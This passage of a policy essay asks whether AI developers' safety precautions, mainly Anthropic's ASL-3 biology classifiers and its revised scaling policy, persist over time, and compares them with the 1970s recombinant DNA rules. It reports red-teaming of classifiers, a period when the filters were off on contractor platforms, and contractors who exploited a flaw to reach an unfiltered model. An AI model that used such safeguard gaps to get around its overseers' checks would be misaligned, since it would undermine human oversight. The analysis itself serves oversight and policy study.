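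If Anthropic narrowed the definition to avoid an awkward finding, it failed, because on November 10 it told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2 itself probably did not meet the threshold.

Crossing the old version of this line could have led to a pause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic instead has to carry out its research on unconventional security, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for threats. It must also test its models' alignment and its safeguards more thoroughly, and submit its Risk Reports to outside review.

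Anthropic announced the finding nine days before its shares began trading, an awkward time to tell investors that AI might soon advance dangerously fast. The timing supports Karnofsky's view that a company will report unwelcome findings more readily when they don't trigger a pause. Securities law may have mattered as much, because a company that hides a material risk from investors can face lawsuits. Critics of the rewrite can point out that Anthropic removed the most expensive consequence of this finding less than nine months before making it.

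### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had revised their competitor clauses in 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI added one, while Google DeepMind narrowed its own.

These changes came before version 3.0, so they can't be examples of other companies using it as an excuse, which is what Williams and Freund feared.

OpenAI's actions in 2026 are evidence that a written threshold can still lead a company to accept a large burden. It paused some of its work on Astra because of its framework's Critical level, and it extended its High safeguards to more models. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had made its written promises more flexible but was still expanding its protections.

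### Why working protections might last longer

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections after dropping the written promises that surrounded them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company was still paying outsiders to attack its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. By October it had also built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared the system's results with those of the outside attacks, completing this goal almost three months early.

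One reason a company might keep a protection that it would no longer agree to build is that it has already paid for the construction. Suppose a protection costs $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and a developer that plans two years ahead values it at $30 million a year. Before the protection is built, two years of it cost $80 million and are worth $60 million, so the developer drops the plan. Once it exists, two more years cost only $20 million, so the developer keeps it, even if the danger and the developer's concern about it haven't changed.

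Now suppose the protection costs $5 million to build and $40 million a year to run. Once it is built, keeping it for two more years would still cost $80 million, so the developer still has a reason to relax it. On this reading, a company responds to future costs and ignores what it has already spent.

The implied pause and security against states fit this reading, because almost all of their burden lay in the future. So does the exemption from Fable's data retention rule. That rule was already in force, but it burdened customers every day. An older example is Anthropic's model testing, which the first version of its policy required every three months. In October 2024, after finishing one round three days late, Anthropic extended the interval to six months and said the shorter one had forced staff to put frequent tests ahead of better ones. Testing was already a working practice, but each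 round took as much effort as the last.

Karnofsky says public reporting also helps protect working safeguards. When Anthropic's staff considered changing the classifiers or granting an exemption, someone often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report on ASL-3. The company doesn't have to write such an explanation for a protection it never built.

However, ASL-3 may have survived because it was affordable. Companies tend to build the protections they can afford and postpone the rest, so working protections would outlast promised ones even if having been built did nothing to help them survive. A company has little reason to remove classifiers that need less and less computing. A better test would be whether a company keeps a working protection that stays expensive while rivals do without it.

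Some cases do not fit this pattern. Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 early, though keeping it would have required little more than staff time. The company may have wanted to avoid being held later to tests it had chosen too soon, although the only reason it gave was complexity. OpenAI, by contrast, accepted a large new burden when it paused some Astra work over a danger it had not demonstrated. It had recently had a serious incident, which may have made the burden easier to justify.

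The policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei disagreed about which evidence of Anthropic's commitment to safety matters more. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how Calvin listed version 3.0 among reasons to doubt that commitment, and Amodei answered with a list of costly things the company had done, including its aggressive biology filter and the delay of Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that they were costly. But Anthropic had already narrowed the biology filter by then, so its launch shows that the company was willing to accept a large burden but not that it would do so indefinitely.

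The strongest evidence against that reading came on November 30, 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted more time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and was not responding to an incident. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that it also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects and postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough. Nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic chose a costly delay that no rival had matched.

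The six-week delay is much shorter than the pause the old policy implied, which Karnofsky thought might last for years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", although he wants to slow it down. He considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, and six weeks is a borderline case.

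Anthropic was also under pressure to be more careful. By November 24, more than 1,000 people had signed a statement about the company's risk-taking (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). The statement came out the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The delay may have cost the company less than it seemed to, since its shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

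## A precedent: the recombinant DNA rules of 1974 to 1982

Nobody knows yet whether Anthropic's remaining protections will last, because the oldest have been in place for less than two years. The outcome of a similar case in biology is known. In 1974, biologists stopped some genetic experiments because they could not rule out a danger. In 1976, the US government introduced strict safety rules for this research, and by about 1982 it had relaxed most of them.

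### What scientists feared

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA with enzymes, attach a gene to a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry) and put the plasmid into a bacterium. As the bacterium multiplies, it copies the new gene and may also make the protein the gene codes for. Researchers usually worked with *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut.

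Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz hoped to copy its genes in *E. coli*. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg in June 1971 to object that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes among people. Berg postponed the experiment.

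In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and to put off joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. Nobody had shown that these experiments were dangerous, but *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) says that every laboratory observed the pause.

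Some Europeans suspected that the moratorium had a commercial or scientific motive. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes Charles Weissmann, a biologist in Zürich, who had heard a colleague accuse the Americans of creating a "closed shop". The suspicion was that the Americans would keep exploring their own early results while the moratorium kept everyone else out.

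### From a pause to written rules

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules, although they had little data about the danger. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they adopted two principles: scientists should plan containment as part of each experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

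The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, which required little beyond normal laboratory practice, to P4, which required the equivalent of a military germ warfare laboratory. They also required biological containment, which meant using bacteria and plasmids unlikely to survive or spread outside the laboratory. Researchers had to wait for the NIH to certify a new plasmid before using it.

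Laboratories needed special rooms for much of this work. The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978) reports that the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert worked in a P3 laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a year because Harvard had not finished its own. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory built a high-containment facility in Heidelberg that became obsolete soon afterwards, when governments relaxed the rules. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in 1975, estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half his time from 1976 to 1978.

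### The race to make human insulin

Gilbert's group was one of three leading teams trying to get bacteria to make human insulin. The other two were at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and at Genentech, which the UCSF scientist Herbert Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded in 1976.

The two university teams copied natural genes, which could teach them more about how genes work. Stern explains in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (1995) that this choice also put them under the NIH rules. They could work with rat genes in a laboratory with controlled air, changes of clothing and monitored waste, but human genes required P4 containment. Genentech had chemists build the insulin gene from its components. The guidelines did not cover synthetic DNA, so the company could work in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco.

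Genentech chose this method partly because of the rules. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory and had seen breaches of the rules derail other projects. Arthur Riggs, a scientist Genentech hired to help make the gene, later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

One of those breaches took place at UCSF, where Axel Ullrich began putting the rat insulin gene into bacteria in January 1977 with a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. The team eventually destroyed the bacteria, repeated the work with a certified plasmid and published the second experiment without mentioning the first. Stern acknowledges that Ullrich may have made an honest mistake, but Yi reports that the team kept studying the first bacteria after it discovered the breach. An observer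 in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Competition may therefore have weakened the protection in practice before the NIH relaxed its rules.

When the university teams moved on to human genes in 1978, both had to leave the country. Gilbert took three colleagues to Porton Down, a British military research centre with a P4 laboratory, where they had one month to work. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he recalls bringing "a laboratory in a kit", showering on the way in and out, and having gas masks at hand in case an alarm went off. After much work, the team discovered that its genetic material had been contaminated during preparations for the trip, and it had no time to start again. Ullrich went to France, where the rules were slightly looser,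 but contamination spoiled his materials too. Genentech's team succeeded on August 24, 1978, and the company soon signed a contract with the drug maker Eli Lilly.

The rules were only one of the factors that decided the race. Contamination ruined both trips, although a team working at home could have replaced its materials and tried again. Stern gives more weight to Genentech's focus on a single product, while the universities also had students to train and scientific questions to answer. Stern thinks that even if Gilbert had succeeded at Porton Down, his team would have been much further than Genentech from a product a company could sell.

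The NIH was worried that scientists might copy unknown fragments of animal or viral DNA along with the gene they wanted. Genentech's method largely avoided this danger because its chemists knew the whole sequence they were building, so the company's success also does not show that a less careful competitor won. In this case, the burden of a precaution encouraged a company to find a safer technique.

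### How the NIH relaxed the rules

Pressure to relax the guidelines came from both Europe and the United States. In November 1977 a committee of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading biologists, called for much weaker containment, especially for work with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. French officials then approved an experiment with DNA from an adenovirus, which causes respiratory infections, in a P3 laboratory. The US guidelines required the stricter P4 level for the same work. When the NIH held public hearings that December, the *New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing studies that the American rules blocked.

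In January 1978, virologists from the United States and Europe met in Ascot, England. They concluded that copying a virus's DNA in bacteria was no more dangerous than working with the virus itself, and usually less so. The NIH adopted most of their recommendations in its revised guidelines of December 1978. In the revision, the NIH also suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. Until then, scientists who wanted fewer precautions had carried most of the burden of proof.

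By 1980 some of the scientists who had organised Asilomar wanted to make the remaining rules voluntary and abolish the NIH committee that oversaw them. Fredrickson and the committee's chair, the former congressman Ray Thornton, relaxed the rules further but kept the committee. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that by about 1982 the NIH had left what little oversight remained to local institutions.

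### Did evidence or competition drive the change?

Researchers tested the danger directly, but their main results came too late to explain the 1978 revision. In the European test, scientists joined plasmid DNA to DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, and measured how well the combined molecules infected mouse cells. None was as infectious as the virus's own DNA, and most were much less so. The work took two years. Scientists had heard progress reports before the revision, but not the final results, which EMBO's committee used in February 1980 to argue for simpler rules. The NIH announced the results of its own test in 1979. Fredrickson partly blames the delay on the containment rules, which made it harder to do the experiments that could measure the risk.

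The design of the American test is also open to criticism. A column in Grist describes a 1976 transcript that the historian Susan Wright found in an archive, in which NIH virologists discuss which bacteria to use. They chose weakened bacteria over ones more likely to thrive in the test animals, and one virologist said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology". According to the column, some of the animals developed tumours anyway. The column is a polemic against genetic engineering, and its charge that the scientists "fudged" the test is too simple. Weakened bacteria were a sensible choice for testing whether work under the guidelines was safe, but they could not show how bad an accident with a hardier strain might be.

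Other findings did arrive in time. By 1977 specialists largely agreed that K-12 was a safe host. Biologists had also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions, which a cell has to edit out before it can use the gene. Bacteria appeared to lack the machinery for this, so a natural animal gene was less likely to work in them than scientists had feared. Yi lists this discovery among the reasons for the 1978 revision. The discovery was less reassuring about genes without interruptions.

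The lack of accidents was weak evidence of safety in 1978, after only two and a half years of work under strict containment. The record became much more informative after the NIH relaxed the rules. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that scientists had done millions of experiments over 20 years with no documented harm to public health. The original fears now look greatly exaggerated, but the officials who revised the guidelines could not have known that.

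Competition also mattered. Cassata and de Chadarevian show that EMBO's committee wanted to limit the rules before it had test results. In February 1976, before the NIH guidelines were issued, the committee called them the upper limit of what was necessary. It planned its risk experiments partly to get the restrictions reduced. Americans heard that Europe was moving ahead. After the NIH relaxed its rules, EMBO argued that stricter European rules would put Europe's biologists at a disadvantage. Williams and colleagues fear the same pattern among AI developers.

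Historians and participants disagree about how to weigh these causes. Berg and Singer, who helped organise Asilomar, describe a system that started out strict and allowed "timely relaxation" as scientists learned more. Wright, in *Molecular Politics*, gives more weight to the struggle between scientists, companies and other interest groups for control of a powerful technology. She argues that the science remained too uncertain to require any particular policy. Cassata and de Chadarevian's account supports her view that competition was important, though it also describes scientific meetings and experiments that could have turned out differently.

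Walters thinks the strict rules may have lasted too long. The 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for revising them, so a proposal to change them could look like an attempt to break them. By the start of 1979, Maxine Singer, an early advocate of caution, was complaining that the NIH was relaxing them too slowly. Walters still considers the original caution reasonable and estimates that it delayed the research by two or three years at most. If he is right, the NIH kept the rules for some time despite their burden, even with several teams racing to use the technology.

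The relaxations of 1980 to 1982 were mostly evidence-based removal, since by then scientists had results from experiments designed to measure the danger. The 1978 revision is harder to classify. The NIH had good scientific reasons to lower containment for K-12 and for many viruses, but it acted before the direct tests were complete, and fear of falling behind probably affected the timing. The new burden of proof also made it harder to justify a precaution when the evidence was unclear. That part of the revision was closer to a rollback, even though it turned out well.

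### How far the comparison goes

The federal government funded most recombinant DNA research in American laboratories, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withdrawing grants. Universities could therefore expect most of their American rivals to face the same rules. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients without permission. The NIH penalised his existing grants and limited his chances of getting new ones for three years. It could not use grants to enforce the guidelines at private companies such as Genentech, although some companies voluntarily submitted their plans for review. Frontier AI developers are more like Genentech than a university, since they raise their own money and no public funder can impose rules on all of them.

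Biologists could also test the event they feared fairly directly, by exposing mice or mouse cells to the altered DNA. AI developers have no such test for the worst kinds of misuse. Another difference is that the biologists were mainly worried about accidents. A strain of bacteria survives outside a laboratory equally well whether or not someone is trying to get around the rules, but the danger from an AI model depends partly on how determined and skilled its attackers are.

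Finally, the basic materials of genetic research changed slowly enough for the tests to remain useful. Scientists had first grown K-12 in the 1920s and were still using it when the European experiment ended, so the results of a two-year test were relevant to their current work. Tests of AI models go out of date much sooner.

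## Designs that help a precaution last

If an AI developer decides in advance how it will judge whether to keep a precaution, it can avoid the trouble the NIH had revising its 1976 guidelines. Other designs reduce the burden of the precaution or impose it on rivals too.

### A review date and a removal test

In 1998, in a case about a ban on British beef exports, the EU's highest court ruled that EU institutions could act on a health risk before its reality and seriousness were fully apparent. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) then set out the classic conditions for a provisional precaution of this kind.

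Officials should begin with an identified danger and as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. The measure should be proportionate to the level of protection society has chosen and should not aim for zero risk. Officials should consider less restrictive measures that would protect equally well. They should also compare the costs and benefits of acting and of doing nothing, giving public health more weight than money. They have to review the measure as the science develops, and they may make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence.

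The Commission keeps a precaution in place for as long as the evidence is inconclusive and the risk still seems too high to impose on society, rather than for a fixed period. If the precaution expired automatically after two years, a manufacturer that disliked it would only have to wait. But a precaution that continues by default gives its supporters little reason to hurry the research, so the Commission warns officials not to use tight budgets or political priorities to excuse long delays. AI developers face the same temptation to delay research once a safeguard is keeping the risk low. A review date is more useful as a deadline for that research than as an expiry date for the safeguard.

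Deciding who must produce the evidence is harder for AI. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives have to show that their products are safe before selling them in the EU. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that for most other products, consumers have to demonstrate the danger, though officials can shift that burden in particular cases. An AI developer that adopts its own precaution imposes the restriction, loses sales from it and controls most of the evidence. It could assign the research to people who neither sell the model nor run the safeguard.

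Anthropic's ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 met part of the Commission's standard because Anthropic left open the possibility of removing them. But its announcement gave no date for deciding whether to remove them and no result that would settle that decision.

Anthropic could have set a fuller removal test, such as lifting the biology filter if a trial showed that the model made novices at most 1.5 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The trial with 153 novices would not have met this test, because the plausible range for the effect reached 2.62 times. Even if the models had made no difference, a trial would have needed roughly 370 people to have an even chance of passing. Trials are slow, so such a test could clear an old model but probably not the newest one. That would still be useful, since a developer could send blocked requests to a model that had passed.

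Anthropic has removed at least one small precaution because of evidence, and it published its reason. In 2026 it began checking samples of its training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution, a public document about how the model should behave. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. A later check of another sample also found nothing. However, Anthropic had not said beforehand what result would justify stopping, and it had designed the check to find conflicts that Claude itself could detect.

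### Goals that a company can reach

A developer can also choose precautions that it expects to be able to carry out. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that are meant to be ambitious but achievable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that when choosing each goal, staff asked who would have to take part and whether those people thought it could be done. They also imagined situations in which they would regret the promise because other work would reduce risk more. People who have agreed that a goal is feasible have less reason to resist it later.

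These goals are not firm commitments, but Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it failed to meet it. The Roadmap's public log lists twelve updates between April and October 2026, which give some idea of how this works.

The clearest success was the automated system for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic had been only moderately confident that the system could match the hundreds of outsiders in its bounty programme. In the final comparison, the system attacked three generations of biology classifiers with eight questions each. It beat the best human attack in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the bounty programme. Before loosening a filter, Anthropic could now use the system to attack the old and new versions and publish both results, which would help outsiders tell a refinement from a rollback.

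Another project examined how extreme security would affect productivity. In May Anthropic postponed the first phase by four and a half months to speed up more ordinary security work. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure the effect on productivity, and it planned to run some systems for serving models in isolated environments soon. It had done little on the accompanying physical security. Small experiments like these are a precaution that takes relatively little effort, and they let the company learn how much a protection would slow its work before it has to decide whether to adopt it.

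The main objection is that achievable goals may be too low. Anthropic's first goals included writing an internal report on data retention and starting one to three security research projects, and it was highly confident that it would do both. Mowshowitz found the first Roadmap mostly very high level, though with some good details. When Anthropic meets a goal early, outsiders will struggle to tell whether staff worked well or the goal was easy. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its goals. Outsiders could check those figures more easily, although a company can spend a lot without becoming much safer.

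Anthropic's staff have also debated whether the Roadmap can motivate people as strongly as the old threat of a pause. Karnofsky is fairly optimistic because he thinks public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews are still strong incentives. In October Anthropic retired a goal about keeping Claude's behaviour in line with its constitution, and admitted that it had not tested its arguments about the model's alignment as extensively as it had intended. The Roadmap required Anthropic to disclose this but imposed no other formal consequence.

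A goal based on what a company can do may also fall short of what the danger requires. If only SL4 security would stop the most likely thieves, a company that reaches SL3 on schedule is still exposed. Anthropic's policy deals with this by listing the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help develop novel weapons, the policy says the industry would probably need security close to SL4, while the company promises only its wider ASL-3 protections. Listing both stops the company from presenting the protection it can achieve as sufficient, though the gap in security remains.

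### Having to explain each change

Having to explain changes in public put pressure on Anthropic's staff. Karnofsky likes this pressure because it discourages changes that increase risk but doesn't forbid any particular change. Writing the first ASL-3 report also showed the company where its protections were weakest.

Anthropic's policy now contains a similar duty. The company must either keep the protections it describes in a Risk Report or disclose notable changes, usually in the next Risk Report. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. That requirement does not cover temporary changes, such as the exemption that let some customers use Fable without data retention.

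Anthropic could take about seven months to formally explain a change, though it often announces changes to its products sooner. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and each may describe the situation up to 30 days earlier, so a change made just after one report's cut-off date might not be explained until the next report.

The August 2026 report revealed a serious gap in ASL-3. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the biology classifiers had not worked on the platforms where contractors test and rate Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic's usual monitoring could not detect the problem. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the conversations,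 and the model flagged 1,197 of them. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

ASL-3 is the best example of a precaution that lasted, yet for most of its first year it had a large unintended gap. A duty to explain changes could not have prevented this, because people can only explain changes they know about. The February Risk Report had overlooked the contractor platforms altogether, but the August report disclosed the gap and corrected the February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also concluded that similar faults were more likely than it had thought.

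Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of risk reports, because Anthropic revealed alarming things it could have kept to itself. He also accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, since rules that can never be relaxed would have to be lenient from the start. But he wants a much higher bar for loosening them, especially when a company is responding to a decision it is about to face.

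Explanations are more useful if someone outside the company can reject them. In its February report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which also drew on non-public material, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. When the August report appeared, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of it.

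Publishing information about its safeguards can also put a company at a disadvantage. According to The Next Web, none of Anthropic's rivals has published anything comparable. Someone who sees only the headlines might conclude that Anthropic has the weakest filters, when it may just have disclosed more than its rivals. If every developer had to publish the same information, customers could compare them more fairly and developers would have less reason to stay quiet.

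### Different access for different users

Tiered access, the principle behind trusted access programmes, takes the heaviest burden off specialists. In October 2024, before it had switched on ASL-3, Anthropic described a plan to assess whether an applicant was trustworthy and whether the proposed use was beneficial. This vetting would compensate for the weaker filter given to approved users.

The developer described earlier has a filter that wrongly blocks 5,000 of the 100,000 biology questions it receives each day. If vetted institutes send 60,000 of the 100,000 and the developer exempts those institutes, wrong blocks fall to 2,000 a day. The filter still wrongly blocks one in 20 questions from biologists outside the programme.

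When tiered access exempts some users from the general filter, the developer will receive fewer complaints, especially from its largest customers, and will be under less pressure to loosen the filter. Those still behind it will include students, independent researchers and small companies, who have little influence over the developer. Tiered access can therefore preserve a badly designed precaution as well as a good one, because it exempts the people whose complaints would have led to improvements.

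Under the European Commission's guidelines, officials should treat comparable situations alike unless there are objective grounds for a difference. An existing relationship with a developer makes an institute easier to check, but it is little evidence that the institute's work is safer than an independent scientist's. A laboratory's safety certification would be a fairer criterion, and a small company could meet it too.

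Vetting also takes staff time, which cheaper classifiers don't reduce, and careless vetting gives attackers a new way to get access. Anthropic's contractors were not part of a trusted access programme, but their case shows what can go wrong when many people have a less restricted model. Outside vendors had screened them, and Anthropic found that many vendors could not have stopped even an attacker with basic technical training. If one in 10,000 of those contractors had meant harm, five such people would have been on the platforms.

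In a separate incident in 2026, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, their access included Mythos Preview without its biology classifiers. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. A developer that offers tiered access has to check who people are and keep checking what they do once approved.

### Rules that cover rivals

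If all developers had to use a protection, customers could not escape it by switching to a competitor. Developers could agree on such a rule themselves, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of US antitrust law may stop them. This law restricts agreements between competitors because they often harm customers. For example, if leading developers agreed to pause whenever a model crossed a threshold, regulators might treat this as an agreement to limit output.

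Felstead points out that this fear can discourage cooperation even if it has little legal basis. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination they would allow. Felstead proposes official guidance or new laws to protect specified kinds of cooperation, modelled on existing rules for joint research and information sharing.

AI developers already cooperate on some safety work. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, has an agreement for sharing safety information. Sharing a newly discovered jailbreak does not limit what anyone sells, so it should be easier to defend than a joint pause. But it does less to relieve competitive pressure, because each developer can still weaken its filters.

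Governments can impose common rules without asking competitors to agree. Williams and Freund describe company safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Under SB 53, a large developer can weaken its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to record how and why they changed their frameworks.

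These provisions make the duty to explain a common rule, but they apply to written frameworks. A developer might narrow a classifier without changing its framework if the framework does not describe the classifier in detail. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that regulation had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause. A rival with a weak framework could therefore comply with the law and still offer a less restricted product. Anthropic has promised to publish by January 15, 2027 either a proposal for how governments could influence the pace of AI development or its reasons for deciding against making one.

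### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

A common rule can also backfire if it is too weak and applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use a game in which a general-purpose developer builds a model and a specialist adapts it for a particular market, such as hospitals. The developer first decides how much to invest in performance and safety, then the specialist does the same, and they share the revenue from the finished product. Before they begin, a regulator may set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

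A simplified example with safety alone shows how such a rule can backfire. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product brings in $20 million, which the two companies split equally. The cost to either company, in millions of dollars, is the square of the number of units it adds, so five units cost $25 million and eight cost $64 million. Without a rule, each company adds five units, because a sixth would cost it another $11 million and bring it only $10 million.

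Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with at least eight units. The developer knows the specialist must reach eight, so it adds nothing and leaves the work to the specialist. The product ends up less safe than it was without the rule.

| Rule | Units added by developer | Units added by specialist | Safety of product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
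| No rule | 5 | 5 | 10 | $75 million | $75 million |
| Product must have 8 units, specialist responsible | 0 | 8 | 8 | $80 million | $16 million |
| Developer must add 10 units, product must have 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | $100 million | $100 million |

In the general model, a rule backfires only if its minimum is no higher than the safety level the companies would have reached without it. Such a rule can backfire when it covers the specialist alone or both companies, but not when it covers only the developer. Laufer and colleagues propose setting adequate standards for both. Each company can then invest more because it knows the other can't leave it to do all the work, and with well-chosen standards both can earn more than they would without regulation.

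Writing existing practice into law, which Karnofsky expects governments to find easiest, could therefore weaken protection. A rule that required only specialists to meet today's usual standard could let developers do less. This risk is probably smaller for biological weapons filters. Customers pay little for them, so without a rule a purely commercial developer might provide almost no protection, and a weak rule could then reduce it only slightly. The model includes only one general-purpose developer, so it leaves out how a rule would change competition between developers.

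A strong rule can also keep an unneeded precaution in place. The European Commission says legislators are not allowed to authorise a product that needs official approval, except for testing, until they can evaluate its risk to human health with sufficient certainty. That works for a pesticide if experiments can eventually determine the risk. But the same rule could keep a harmless AI model off the market indefinitely if models change faster than researchers can test them.

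Even a sensible rule may be too detailed. If a law had required the broad biology filter that Fable 5 had in June 2026, Anthropic could not have narrowed it that August without official permission, however good the new classifier was. A law could instead specify how many attacks a filter must stop and let developers choose how. Legislators could also let a regulator revise the technical requirements. The NIH was able to relax its rules on recombinant DNA after two and a half years partly because they were agency guidelines, which it could change without a new law.
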